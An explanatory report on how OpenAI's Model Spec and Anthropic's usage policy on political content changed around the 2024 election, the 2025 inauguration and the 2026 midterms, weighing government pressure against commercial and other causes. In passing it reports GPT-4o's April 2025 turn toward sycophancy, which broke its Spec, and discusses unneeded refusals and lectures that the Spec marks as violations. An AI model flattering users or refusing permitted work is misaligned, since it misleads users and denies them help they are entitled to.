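# How changes of government alter the written behavioral rules of commercial AI models

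## What the written rules of an AI model are, and when governments changed

The written rules of a commercial AI model are the texts in which a company states how its model should behave and what customers may do with it. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models learn to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Nobody programs their answers one by one, so a company that wants a certain kind of answer has to describe it and then train or instruct the model to follow the description. Many of the rules concern weapons, crime or medical advice. Some concern politics, such as whether the model should give opinions on disputed subjects or help a campaign with its leaflets.

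A company can rewrite these texts whenever it likes, so the change of US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025 raised the question of whether AI companies adjust their rules to suit whoever is in power. The answer depends heavily on which of the four main kinds of text one examines. They affect a model's answers in different ways, and outsiders can normally read only some of them.

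### Four kinds of rules

A usage policy is a contract with the customer. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six of the policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only nine restricted political content. A company enforces its policy by capping a customer's queries or closing the account. Developers rarely disclose how they do this, Klyman found, so a company could enforce a political clause more or less strictly without changing its wording. The policy also influences the model itself, though more weakly and indirectly. For example, OpenAI reduced the amount of some material that violated its usage policies in GPT-4's training data.

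A model spec describes how an AI model should behave, whoever is using it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it trains models to follow the text and tests them against it. Some of the contents are hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. Others are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Objectivity is a default, so a user can ask for a one-sided essay. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and it concedes that training may lag behind the text. New text can therefore appear in the Spec some time before any model reflects it.

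The system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, can change a model's behavior much faster. The model reads it anew each time, so an operator who edits it can change how a chatbot behaves within hours, without any training. Users usually cannot see it. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. The promise does not cover outside businesses that build on OpenAI's models and write their own system prompts.

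Rater guidelines are the least visible of the four. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how they were used in ChatGPT's early days. Human reviewers followed written guidance to grade possible answers to sample questions, and the model generalized from their grades to questions no reviewer had seen. Some of the guidance was specific, and some was as broad as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI also held weekly meetings with reviewers to clarify the guidance, so even a complete copy of the document would have left out part of what reviewers learned.

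Usage policies are normally public, since they bind customers. Detailed model specs were rare until recently. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked for such documents among the leading developers and settled on three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Google text came from a 2022 research paper about an experimental chatbot. By November 2026, developers in several parts of the world had begun to publish model specs, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). System prompts are public only where a company chooses to post them.

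Rater guidelines mostly become public through leaks, although OpenAI published the part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics in 2023. In a more typical case, the magazine *Inc.* uncovered a July 2024 version of the safety guidelines of Surge AI, a firm that hires contractors to help train models such as Claude, according to Futurism.

Disclosure has not been improving, either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, including separate ones for the system prompt, permitted and prohibited model behavior, enforcement of the usage policy, and the instructions companies give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers rewrote many indicators between the two editions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test, but they also found that some companies had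 stopped disclosing things they once disclosed. The only indicator on change logs, which are dated records of revisions, covers changes to the model and not to the rules.

### One question, four texts

Suppose a user types: "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?"

The usage policy will probably make no difference to this user, but it matters to a campaign that wants ten thousand personalized messages arguing for the tax. Under any of the nine policies that restrict political content, the campaign could lose its account. Under most of the others, it could lose its account only if it broke a different rule.

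The model spec shapes the answer that an ordinary user gets. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version from May 2024, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the spec's defaults. A model that followed them would set out the arguments about revenue, fairness and investment and leave the verdict to the user. It might also have said very little, as the safest way to avoid changing anyone's mind. The February 2025 version, like the first, doesn't require a yes or no, but it does discourage saying so little. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes its line that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

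An operator can use the system prompt to get a quite different answer from the same model. A bank might instruct its assistant to avoid politics, and the user would get a polite refusal. A taxpayers' lobby might instruct its assistant to argue against the tax. Neither user would necessarily know why the assistant responded as it did.

Rater guidelines affect a model more slowly, and their effect is harder to trace. A reviewer instructed to avoid taking positions will mark down any answer that opens with "Yes". After enough such grades, the model hedges on taxes, and very likely also on rent control and inheritance, which no reviewer graded. Different guidelines would push the model in a different direction. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started a project on "political neutrality" in late 2024. Workers had to challenge its chatbot, Grok, on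 subjects such as socialism and gender identity, and watch for creeping political correctness. Those workers might grade an answer about taxes that dwelt on inequality lower than OpenAI's reviewers would have in 2023, although both companies could describe their aim as neutrality.

### The political dates

Four dates matter for what follows.

- **5 November 2024.** Trump won the presidency. He carried all seven swing states and the popular vote, while Republicans took the Senate and held the House, as Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, recalls.
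- **20 January 2025.** Trump took office.
- **3 November 2026.** Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, with at least 54 Senate seats and, on an estimate that Mesa cites, about 255 House seats. The result ended what the Associated Press (2026), in *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, calls two years of unified Republican control.
- **January 2027.** The new Congress convenes. Trump stays in the White House for two more years.

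These events transferred different kinds of power. The president who took office in January 2025 gained the power to direct federal agencies, sign executive orders and set the terms on which the government buys software. The midterms will let Democrats hold hearings and write bills under the same president. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts investigations in both chambers. A company that adjusts its rules to please the government would have had one obvious direction to move in during 2025, but has had two conflicting ones since November 2026.

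The gaps between vote and handover also help rule out causes. The Biden administration still ran the agencies from 5 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so no order from Trump can explain a revision made in those eleven weeks. Similarly, a subpoena from the new Democratic majorities cannot explain a revision made before January 2027, when they can first issue one. This reasoning requires precise dates. Business Insider's account dates xAI's neutrality project only to "late last year", which could be before or after the 2024 vote.

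### Why a revision might follow an election

When a company revises its rules on political topics a few weeks after an election, there are at least five possible explanations.

The government may have applied pressure through a binding order, a condition on contracts, or what lawyers call jawboning (informal pressure on a company to change the speech it carries or produces). The company may have anticipated pressure and acted before anyone asked. Customers may have wanted the change. The old rule may have been causing a real fault. Or the rule change may have nothing to do with the change of government. We would expect to see something different under each explanation.

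| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pressure | After a demand or threat, and close to any deadline | Repeats officials' own terms | Likely once the demand lapses or power changes hands |
| Anticipation | After the vote and before any demand, perhaps before the inauguration | Fits the winner's themes, without official phrases | Likely when a different winner is in prospect |
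| Commercial demand | After complaints, lost sales or a rival's move | About users, refusals and choice | Only if customers change their minds |
| Correction of a fault | Soon after a specific failure | Narrow, with a clear link to the failure | Unlikely |
| Coincidence | On the company's own schedule | Mostly about other subjects | Unrelated to elections |

Wording is the easiest of these to check, at least for published texts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a Trump administration executive order that sought to limit federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Those phrases are distinctive, so if they appear in a company's rules only after the order, pressure is a much better explanation than chance.

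In practice, correcting a fault is usually hard to distinguish from yielding to political pressure. In early 2024, while Biden was still president, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of US founding fathers and Nazi soldiers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias in training. Google had a real error to fix, but the loudest demands to fix it came from conservatives, who attacked the company over the pictures. If the same thing had happened a year later, fixing it would have looked like obedience to the new administration.

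Commercial demand is just as hard to separate from politics. Voters are also customers, whose tastes can shift along with their votes, and the federal government is a customer too. In some documented cases, public opinion changed the rules without government involvement. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec and adopted changes where the two differed. But companies' stated reasons are often too broad to show which explanation applies. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) appeared 23 days after the inauguration and credited continued research and "external feedback", which could have come from users, paying customers or the White House.

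OpenAI's fuller 2026 account is more specific and does not mention government officials. The company says most updates to the Spec come from public feedback, internal findings, changes in its behavior and safety policies, and new products. However, one of the three goals in the Spec's preamble is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which could include relations with a government, and legal and global affairs staff also comment on drafts. The list is decent evidence that most revisions have ordinary causes, but it cannot rule out pressure behind a particular revision, and a company that had given way to pressure would have little reason to disclose it.

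Spec revisions fall close to elections by chance more often than people usually assume. If a company revises its spec four times a year at random times, the chance that at least one revision falls in the 60 days after a given election is 1 − e^(−4 × 60/365), or about 48 percent. At one revision a year, it is still 15 percent. OpenAI dated its latest Model Spec 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained the update by saying that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". The wording does not support the link to the election that the date suggests.

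The best test of these explanations would be whether a rule change is reversed under a later president. A corrected fault should stay corrected whoever is president, while a concession has no such reason to last. But the first Model Spec dates only from May 2024, and the presidency has changed hands once since then, with the next scheduled change in January 2029. The table also omits one possible explanation, the owner's own politics. Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024, and his politics alone might explain a shift in xAI's rules.

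### Three separate questions

Public argument tends to conflate whether the text changed, whether politics caused the change, and whether the model's answers changed. Dated copies show whether the text changed, if someone kept them. The cause has to be inferred from timing, wording, documents and comparison with other companies. Measuring whether the answers changed requires asking the model the same questions before and after.

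A company can change its written rules without changing its model's answers, because models follow the rules imperfectly. Ahmed and colleagues tested compliance by having each company's model answer prompts and then having a model from the same company judge the answers against that company's rules. Anthropic's models complied about 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. Some of the shortfall comes from the judging. For example, the judge models marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rules called for generic advice in emergencies. Even allowing for that, adding one sentence about political topics may not visibly change the answers users read.

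A model's answers can also change when its written rules do not. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree), which went against the Model Spec then in force. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals in training. Anyone who measured the model's agreement with its users that month would have found a jump that the Spec did not cause.

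News can also change a model's answers without anyone at the company editing a rule. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of roughly 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 election. After Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models linked Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and linked Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers warned that Harris's entry did not necessarily cause these shifts, but a model that draws on recent material could pick up news of her candidacy.

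## OpenAI's Model Spec, compared version by version

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it at least seven times since. Two revisions, dated 12 February 2025 and 29 October 2026, clearly changed the passages on politics. They were also the two largest rewrites and covered nearly every subject in the document, so changes to the political passages are unsurprising.

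OpenAI keeps an archive of released versions of the Model Spec in a public code repository. The archive begins with the second release, from February 2025, so anyone comparing the Spec before and after the change of president has to find the 2024 text elsewhere. The first release was in May 2024, so OpenAI released no version in the eleven weeks between Trump's election and his inauguration.

### The eight versions

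The table's entries for the four revisions from September 2025 to August 2026 are based on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which summarize each revision in a few paragraphs.

| Version | Main changes | Political passages |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version, with objectives, rules and ten defaults | Defaults include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" |
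| 12 February 2025 | Major rewrite with an emphasis on "intellectual freedom" | Large changes |
| 11 April 2025 | Small corrections | Overview's remarks on political neutrality stay the same |
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents, new levels of authority, a section called "No other objectives" | Clarifications in the chapter that contains them |
| 27 October 2025 | Mental health, emotional reliance on chatbots | No change announced |
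| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | No change announced |
| 18 August 2026 | Teenagers, false premises, the limits of what models can do | No change announced, but the guidance on false premises may matter |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganization around five values | Model may take a side when asked |

The revisions between the two big rewrites mostly respond to OpenAI's products and the problems they caused. The September 2025 version accompanied ChatGPT Agent, a product that takes actions on a user's behalf. Under its new rules, such a model should stay within an agreed scope and avoid irreversible steps. The next version extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. OpenAI (2025) changed little in the April text, where one of the visible edits added the word "misalignment" to a list of risks.

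Two entries in the middle of the table could still bear on politics. In September 2025, OpenAI clarified some of the language in the chapter "Seek the truth together", which contains most of the political passages. OpenAI said the edits dealt with the confidentiality of hidden instructions and with suggestions from its public consultation. The August 2026 guidance on false or unsupported premises has no stated connection to politics, but many political questions contain a disputed premise. For example, the answer to a user who asks why an election was stolen depends on how the model treats the word "stolen".

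### What changed in February 2025

The February version removed some political material, expanded some and added some, and these changes point in different directions.

Two politically relevant defaults from 2024 disappeared. One was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which OpenAI (2025) replaced with a rule headed "Don't have an agenda". Under the new rule, the model must never steer a user in pursuit of its own aims. The two rules differ when a user wants to be persuaded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change his mind. The model should argue that taxes pay for essential public services. OpenAI marks it as a violation to reply that the user is entitled to an opinion and that the model isn't there to convince anyone. That reply would have been correct on a plain reading of the 2024 heading.

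OpenAI also removed "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" and divided its subject among several rules. The model must judge similar cases by the same standards, and it must not produce hateful content about protected groups. Neither developers nor users can override those two rules. Users can override a weaker default against gratuitous abuse, for example by asking for a roast. Warmth and empathy moved into the guidance on conversational style. OpenAI thus tightened the limits on what the model itself may write but dropped the general instruction to encourage kindness in other people. Of everything OpenAI removed, that instruction best fits a political explanation, because critics of preachy chatbots were complaining about that kind of encouragement.

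OpenAI kept the heading of the default on objectivity and added detailed instructions. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

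The model's answer depends a lot on how it classifies the question. Whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs is a factual question, and whether to raise it is partly a moral one, but a user will often ask both in the same sentence. The instructions on competing views also leave some room for interpretation. The model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but after an election a view may become more widely accepted without gaining any evidence. A model that followed this instruction faithfully could then give the view more space even though nobody had edited the Spec.

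"Assume best intentions", another default from 2024, became a rule that developers and users cannot override. It now includes a passage on intellectual freedom, which warns against avoiding or censoring topics in ways that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life" if repeated at scale.

The line that calls refusing to discuss a topic a form of agenda comes from the best-known addition, "No topic is off limits". OpenAI's reason is that a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". However, OpenAI gave this section the weakest of its levels of authority. The levels at the time were:

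- **Platform:** nobody outside OpenAI can override the rule.
- **Developer:** the rule holds unless a developer overrides it.
- **User:** either a developer or a user can override the rule, but only explicitly.
- **Guideline:** context alone can override the rule.

"No topic is off limits" is a guideline in the Model Spec, but the objectivity default is a user-level rule, so a hint in the conversation shouldn't be enough to make the model partisan. OpenAI later explained that defaults such as objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

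The February version also strictly prohibits the model, at platform level, from helping anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The 2024 list of defaults has no similar rule. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it must refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a series of posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young people in Britain by dwelling on their economic anxieties.

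In the hardest of these examples, a 41-year-old father describes himself, says which candidate he favors and asks the model to change his view. The model should offer general arguments for the other candidate but decline to tailor them to him. OpenAI explained that otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the target. It added that it was exploring ways to let its models engage with more political content, so the rule may be temporary. OpenAI included this restriction in a February 2025 release that it presented as an expansion of freedom.

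### The worked examples

The rules on objectivity are general enough that both parties could endorse them. The examples are more revealing, because OpenAI had to decide which wrong answers were worth warning against. OpenAI says it keeps the examples few and usually picks hard prompts close to a decision boundary.

The February text includes the tax question from the previous section almost word for word, and its sample answer presents both sides without taking one. On affirmative action, the model can either decline to give an opinion and offer to present different perspectives, or summarize the two sides and ask what the user thinks.

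Both answers violate the Model Spec if a developer has instructed the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should then argue that the policy is inherently contradictory because it discriminates by race to end racial discrimination. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction.

Three other examples have a clearer political direction:

- **Independence Day.** A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate it. The right answer begins "Absolutely!" The wrong answer recommends amplifying underrepresented voices and supporting causes that promote equity, which OpenAI criticizes for its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism".
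- **Test scores.** A user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education. The model should look them up and report them (1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students in 2024), with a note that socioeconomic status and access to good schools affect the differences. Refusing is the violation.
- **Misgendering.** A user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and allows only a yes or a no. The right answer is yes. Both "no" and a paragraph about complexity are violations.

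In all three cases, the wrong answer is one that a conservative critic would blame on left-wing bias. None has a counterpart in which the model lectures an American user from the right. When the text came out, TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* also linked the objectivity section to the kind of responses that some conservative commentators had criticized.

Other examples don't fit this pattern. The model should refuse to write a roommate ad that excludes white people or to help a pupil taunt a gay classmate. It should write an argument for Stalin as a good leader if a user asks for one, with a reminder that his regime killed millions. When a user asks whether it prefers the current or the former president, it should decline to choose. One of the answers OpenAI marks as a violation states a preference for the current president, who by the date of publication was Trump.

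The slant could also have a cause unrelated to politics in Washington. If OpenAI's models were making most of their political mistakes in one direction, a list of mistakes to avoid would lean the same way. OpenAI could have chosen the Independence Day example because ChatGPT kept giving that sort of answer.

### The missing words in the economic blueprint

A month before the February release, OpenAI dropped the statement that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default" from its "economic blueprint", a set of proposals for US AI policy addressed mainly to the government. TechCrunch reported the change in January 2025, while Trump was still president-elect. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was streamlining the document, and that other texts, including the Model Spec, already made the point about objectivity.

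The blueprint is useful evidence of how OpenAI was thinking about political language at the time, though it isn't one of the company's written rules, since no model is trained on it and no customer agrees to it. OpenAI made the edit before the inauguration, so no order from the new administration can explain it, but the company may have been anticipating the change of government.

It is harder to see what OpenAI would have gained. As TechCrunch noted, Trump's allies were then accusing chatbots of censoring conservatives, and David Sacks, his choice to oversee AI policy, had singled out ChatGPT. They would probably have welcomed a promise of unbiased models. OpenAI may have worried that they would use the promise against it whenever ChatGPT gave an answer they disliked, or it may just have wanted to keep a policy paper out of the argument over what "unbiased" means.

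The official explanation holds up reasonably well. The Model Spec already contained the objectivity default, and a month later OpenAI published far more on the subject than it had cut. But removing one short statement barely streamlines a document, and the explanation doesn't cover why OpenAI chose this one.

### Did politics shape the February version?

The case for political influence starts with the release date, 23 days into the new presidency, when the president's allies were attacking ChatGPT for its politics. The text addressed their complaints by condemning refusals to discuss controversial topics, using the word "censor", and including examples in which the model's mistake was to be too progressive. OpenAI also emphasized this part in its announcement, which has a separate section on "upholding intellectual freedom" but gives no comparable prominence to the ban on targeted political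 manipulation.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that it hadn't made the changes to appease the Trump administration, and that its embrace of intellectual freedom reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control.

The published texts support OpenAI's claim much better on neutrality than on engagement. "Assume an objective point of view" was in the Spec in May 2024, when Biden was president and still running for re-election. In rater guidelines published in 2023, OpenAI had already told reviewers to avoid taking positions on controversial topics. But the demand that the model engage with every controversial topic doesn't appear among the 2024 defaults, one of which came close to discouraging it. OpenAI could still have held both views for years and written down only one.

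Much of the February version was probably drafted under Biden, who was president for all but 23 days of the nine months between the first version and the second. TechRadar's headline gives its length as 187 pages, and OpenAI is unlikely to have written most of them in the 23 days after the inauguration. OpenAI also says that it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the model's behavior and proposed rules, and that their early responses led to some of the changes. Running the studies and revising the text in response would have taken time.

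The election may still have influenced the passages that look political. The release came 99 days after the election, and somebody could have added the Independence Day example in an afternoon. OpenAI hasn't published its drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given paragraph dates from July 2024 or from the week before publication.

Stronger evidence against a purely political motive is that OpenAI also discouraged refusals and lectures on subjects with little connection to the election in the same release. OpenAI wanted the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without first discussing ethics, and to respond to "legal insider trading" by explaining when executives may trade their own company's shares. It was also exploring how to allow erotica for adults, after many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode". These changes look like a response to customers tired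 of refusals, and the new rule about controversial topics could easily have come from the same complaints.

The wording offers little evidence of direct government pressure. The administration's distinctive demands, for "truth-seeking" models with "ideological neutrality", came in an executive order of July 2025. The chapter title "Seek the truth together" resembles the first phrase, but OpenAI published it five months before the order, so it can't have been copied from there.

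The four revisions in the thirteen months after the July order were mostly not about politics. That doesn't show that OpenAI was acting independently of the administration's wishes, because the February 2025 text had already given conservative critics much of what they wanted, and a compliant company would have had little left to change.

OpenAI was already working toward fewer refusals and had a neutrality policy before the election. But the election probably affected how the company presented the change, and may have affected which examples it chose. Nothing in the published texts shows that an official asked for the changes.

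### How pressure could reach the text

OpenAI's description of its drafting process shows several less obvious ways political pressure could affect the Spec without an official dictating a sentence.

The most direct way for politics to influence the Model Spec is through the goal of maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate". In the February and April 2025 versions, OpenAI explained that this meant protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm". A government can sue, investigate or regulate a company, and a president's allies can damage its reputation by attacking it in public. A reviewer who took this goal seriously would therefore have a legitimate reason, under OpenAI's own framework, to worry about how people in Washington would react to a passage.

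The goal can also affect how a model applies OpenAI's rules. It sits in the preamble, which OpenAI says is not a direct instruction to the model but should help settle ambiguities in the rest of the document. Under the February text, the model should also make reasonable assumptions about what the people involved want, including OpenAI. This could lead a model to be especially careful with answers likely to embarrass the company. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this for politics, and the explicit rules on objectivity should take precedence, but the goal leaves some room for such caution in unclear cases.

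Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Staff from policy, legal, communications and global affairs review drafts alongside researchers and engineers, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Many of these people deal with governments as part of their jobs. If one of them objected to an example because it might provoke the White House, OpenAI could remove it before publication even if no official had said anything about it, and there would be no evidence of this outside the company.

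A government requirement could also enter the Spec through a routine revision. One ordinary reason OpenAI gives for revising the Spec is a change in its higher-level policies or commitments. If OpenAI accepted a government contract with conditions on political neutrality, it might change the Spec to match, and the release notes could truthfully describe this as a policy update.

The number of people involved also provides some protection, because a partisan edit would have to get past many colleagues, some of whom would object and some of whom might talk to reporters. OpenAI argues that published rules restrain it "by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of the wording, because anyone has been able to compare one version with the next since February 2025. The reasons for a change are harder to find, because the release notes describe what changed and rarely who wanted it.

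### The promise about system messages

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "red-line principles", which are commitments about the company's own conduct that apply to all deployments of its models. The list begins with severe harms such as crimes against humanity. It also includes OpenAI's promise not to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the part of the system prompt that the company itself writes. This promise bears more directly on political pressure than any other in the Spec.

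The February and April 2025 overviews don't contain the red lines. The September 2025 release notes mention "expanded context" in the overview on OpenAI's goals for safe behavior and use, so OpenAI probably added the red lines then. If so, the promise came less than two months after the executive order on ideological neutrality. The two may be connected, but the promise would protect users against a tilt in either direction, including one that the White House wanted.

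The promise matters because OpenAI could otherwise make ChatGPT favor one party by editing a system message, without changing the Spec. To do that now, OpenAI would have to break the promise or publicly withdraw it.

The promise covers only intentional changes, so it doesn't apply to a clumsy instruction that happens to favor one side. It also covers system messages but not training. A model trained to lean left or right would violate the objectivity default, but OpenAI can rewrite that default at any time.

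Compliance is also difficult to check. The February 2025 text forbids models to reveal system messages or even to confirm or deny what is in them, so outsiders would have to infer a breach from the model's answers. OpenAI has tests that measure such answers, including the political-bias test described in its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* and broader tests of compliance with the Spec, but the company runs them itself.

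Another new section from September 2025, "No other objectives", restricts what OpenAI may train its models to pursue. OpenAI describes it as a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This description mentions commercial motives but not political ones. A company that wanted to reassure users about government influence could address it there.

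### What October 2026 did to the political passages

The latest version reorganizes the rules around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also adjusted some defaults and removed much of the detailed style guidance.

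Objectivity is still the default in the new version. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when a user asks, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Letting the model take a side on request seems to be a real change, because Mowshowitz limited his comparison of the two texts to what looked new and important, and one of his headings is about picking a side.

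The size of the change depends on what "take a side" means. Since February 2025, the model has been supposed to write an argument for almost any position if a user asks for one. But when asked for its own view on affirmative action, it could answer that it had no opinion. In OpenAI's example of a user who insists that it pick a side, the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin. Under that kind of pressure, it was also supposed to remind the user that its answer didn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's view. If the 2026 text lets the model give a sincere verdict on a political question, it is the biggest change to the political passages since February 2025, but if it only restates the permission to argue a case, very little has changed.

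Under either interpretation, neither party clearly benefits. Conservatives and progressives can both ask the model to take a side, and the rule doesn't favor either answer. The date gives little reason for suspicion, since nobody knew on 29 October who would win the midterms, and the Republican administration was in office before and after them.

The rewrite also has less direct political effects. It includes the value of human agency, which Newsroom America explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value continues an idea from February 2025, when OpenAI justified the ban on agendas by calling the forming of opinions "a core part of human autonomy". Mowshowitz quotes a new passage that extends the idea to society as a whole. In that passage, a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency, even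 if it means well. This gives the model another reason not to push users toward a political conclusion it considers right.

OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms. This could become contentious because people disagree about norms on subjects such as gender and religion, and some norms shift after elections. How contentious it becomes will depend largely on which norms OpenAI's examples treat as settled.

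The Spec's language about kindness has also continued to shrink. In 2024 kindness was part of a default alongside fairness. By 2025 the Spec had a section headed "Love humanity", which OpenAI removed in October 2026 along with other material that it classed as style. Mowshowitz disliked the decision and objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The same cut removed the "Be curious" section, although curiosity is not a partisan value. This weakens the case that political influence explains the loss of progressive-sounding language across two years.

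The red-line principles have not changed, so the promise about system messages still stands. The change to the rules on taking sides may take longer to show up in practice. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, so a user who asked ChatGPT for its view on affirmative action in November 2026 might still have been told it had none.

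## Rules on political content and elections at Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple

Companies adopt some rules on political content because an election is coming and others because of who won. The first kind takes effect before a vote, treats every party alike and is likely to return before the next vote. For example, a chatbot might link to official voting information each autumn before an election. The second kind appears after a particular party wins, suits that party, and would probably have been different if the other side had won. Companies revise both kinds around elections, so the date of a revision isn't enough to tell them apart. Whether the rule favors one side and what the company did before the next election can help distinguish them.

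The available evidence varies a lot among these four companies. Anthropic publishes its usage policy, constitution and large parts of its system prompts, and keeps old versions of the policy and prompts online. Google and Meta have announced their political changes mainly in blog posts and press statements. Apple's rater guidelines became public only through a leak.

### Anthropic's usage policy

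Anthropic was strictest about political uses of Claude in the months before the 2024 election and has relaxed its rules twice since. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of the policy, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The table shows how four of them treat three things a campaign or lobby group might want from Claude, assuming the content is truthful and its source is clear.

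| In force from | A leaflet for a candidate | Letters tailored to individual voters | Lobbying on a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Banned for businesses | Banned for businesses | Banned for businesses |
| 6 June 2024 | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone |
| 15 September 2025 | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| 12 November 2026 | Allowed | No general ban | Allowed |

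Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, as well as for social scoring and parole decisions. The restrictions didn't apply to a private person who wanted help with a letter to a newspaper.

In June 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to everyone. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited using Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, this barred a student from using Claude to write an op-ed in favor of a new bike lane. The same section also prohibited lobbying, false information about candidates or voting, and attempts to obstruct the counting of votes.

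Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, although it extended the ban from businesses to all users. A note of 28 May 2024 in Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* says the change was made for "greater clarity" about what counts as lobbying and campaigning, and Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) repeated this explanation four weeks before the vote. The ban applied equally to Democrats and Republicans, and Anthropic wrote it months before the result was known, so at the time it appeared to be a response to the election schedule.

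The first relaxation came under Trump, in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), dated 15 August. The company said the old ban had been appropriate when the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown, but users had complained that it blocked legitimate uses such as policy research, civic education and political writing. The new text replaced the general ban with prohibitions on deception, disruption of elections, and "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". It allowed lobbying as long as the lobbyist didn't use false or fabricated information.

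Trump's executive order on ideological neutrality is a poor explanation for this change, although Anthropic announced the change about three weeks after the order and listed "regulatory developments" among its general reasons for updating the policy. The order concerned how models answer questions, while Anthropic changed what campaigns and lobbyists could do with Claude. Democratic campaigns gained as much as Republican ones. Commercial demand fits Anthropic's stated reason much better, because a company that sells writing software loses customers when it forbids them to write about politics.

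After the change, a model that refused to write a candidate's leaflet, as Anthropic's policy required in 2024, would have failed one of the company's 2026 tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the test, which used 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, and gives "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600.

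### The October 2026 revision

Anthropic announced the current policy on 8 October 2026, 26 days before the midterms, so it cannot have been a response to the Democratic victory, even though it took effect nine days after the vote. The delay does not look suspicious, because Anthropic had also allowed a month between announcement and effect in 2025.

Anthropic has removed its rule against personalized targeting. A campaign may now use Claude to write a different letter to each voter on its list, but it must not send automated messages at scale while concealing that they are artificial. OpenAI, by contrast, prohibited tailored political manipulation in its Model Spec in February 2025.

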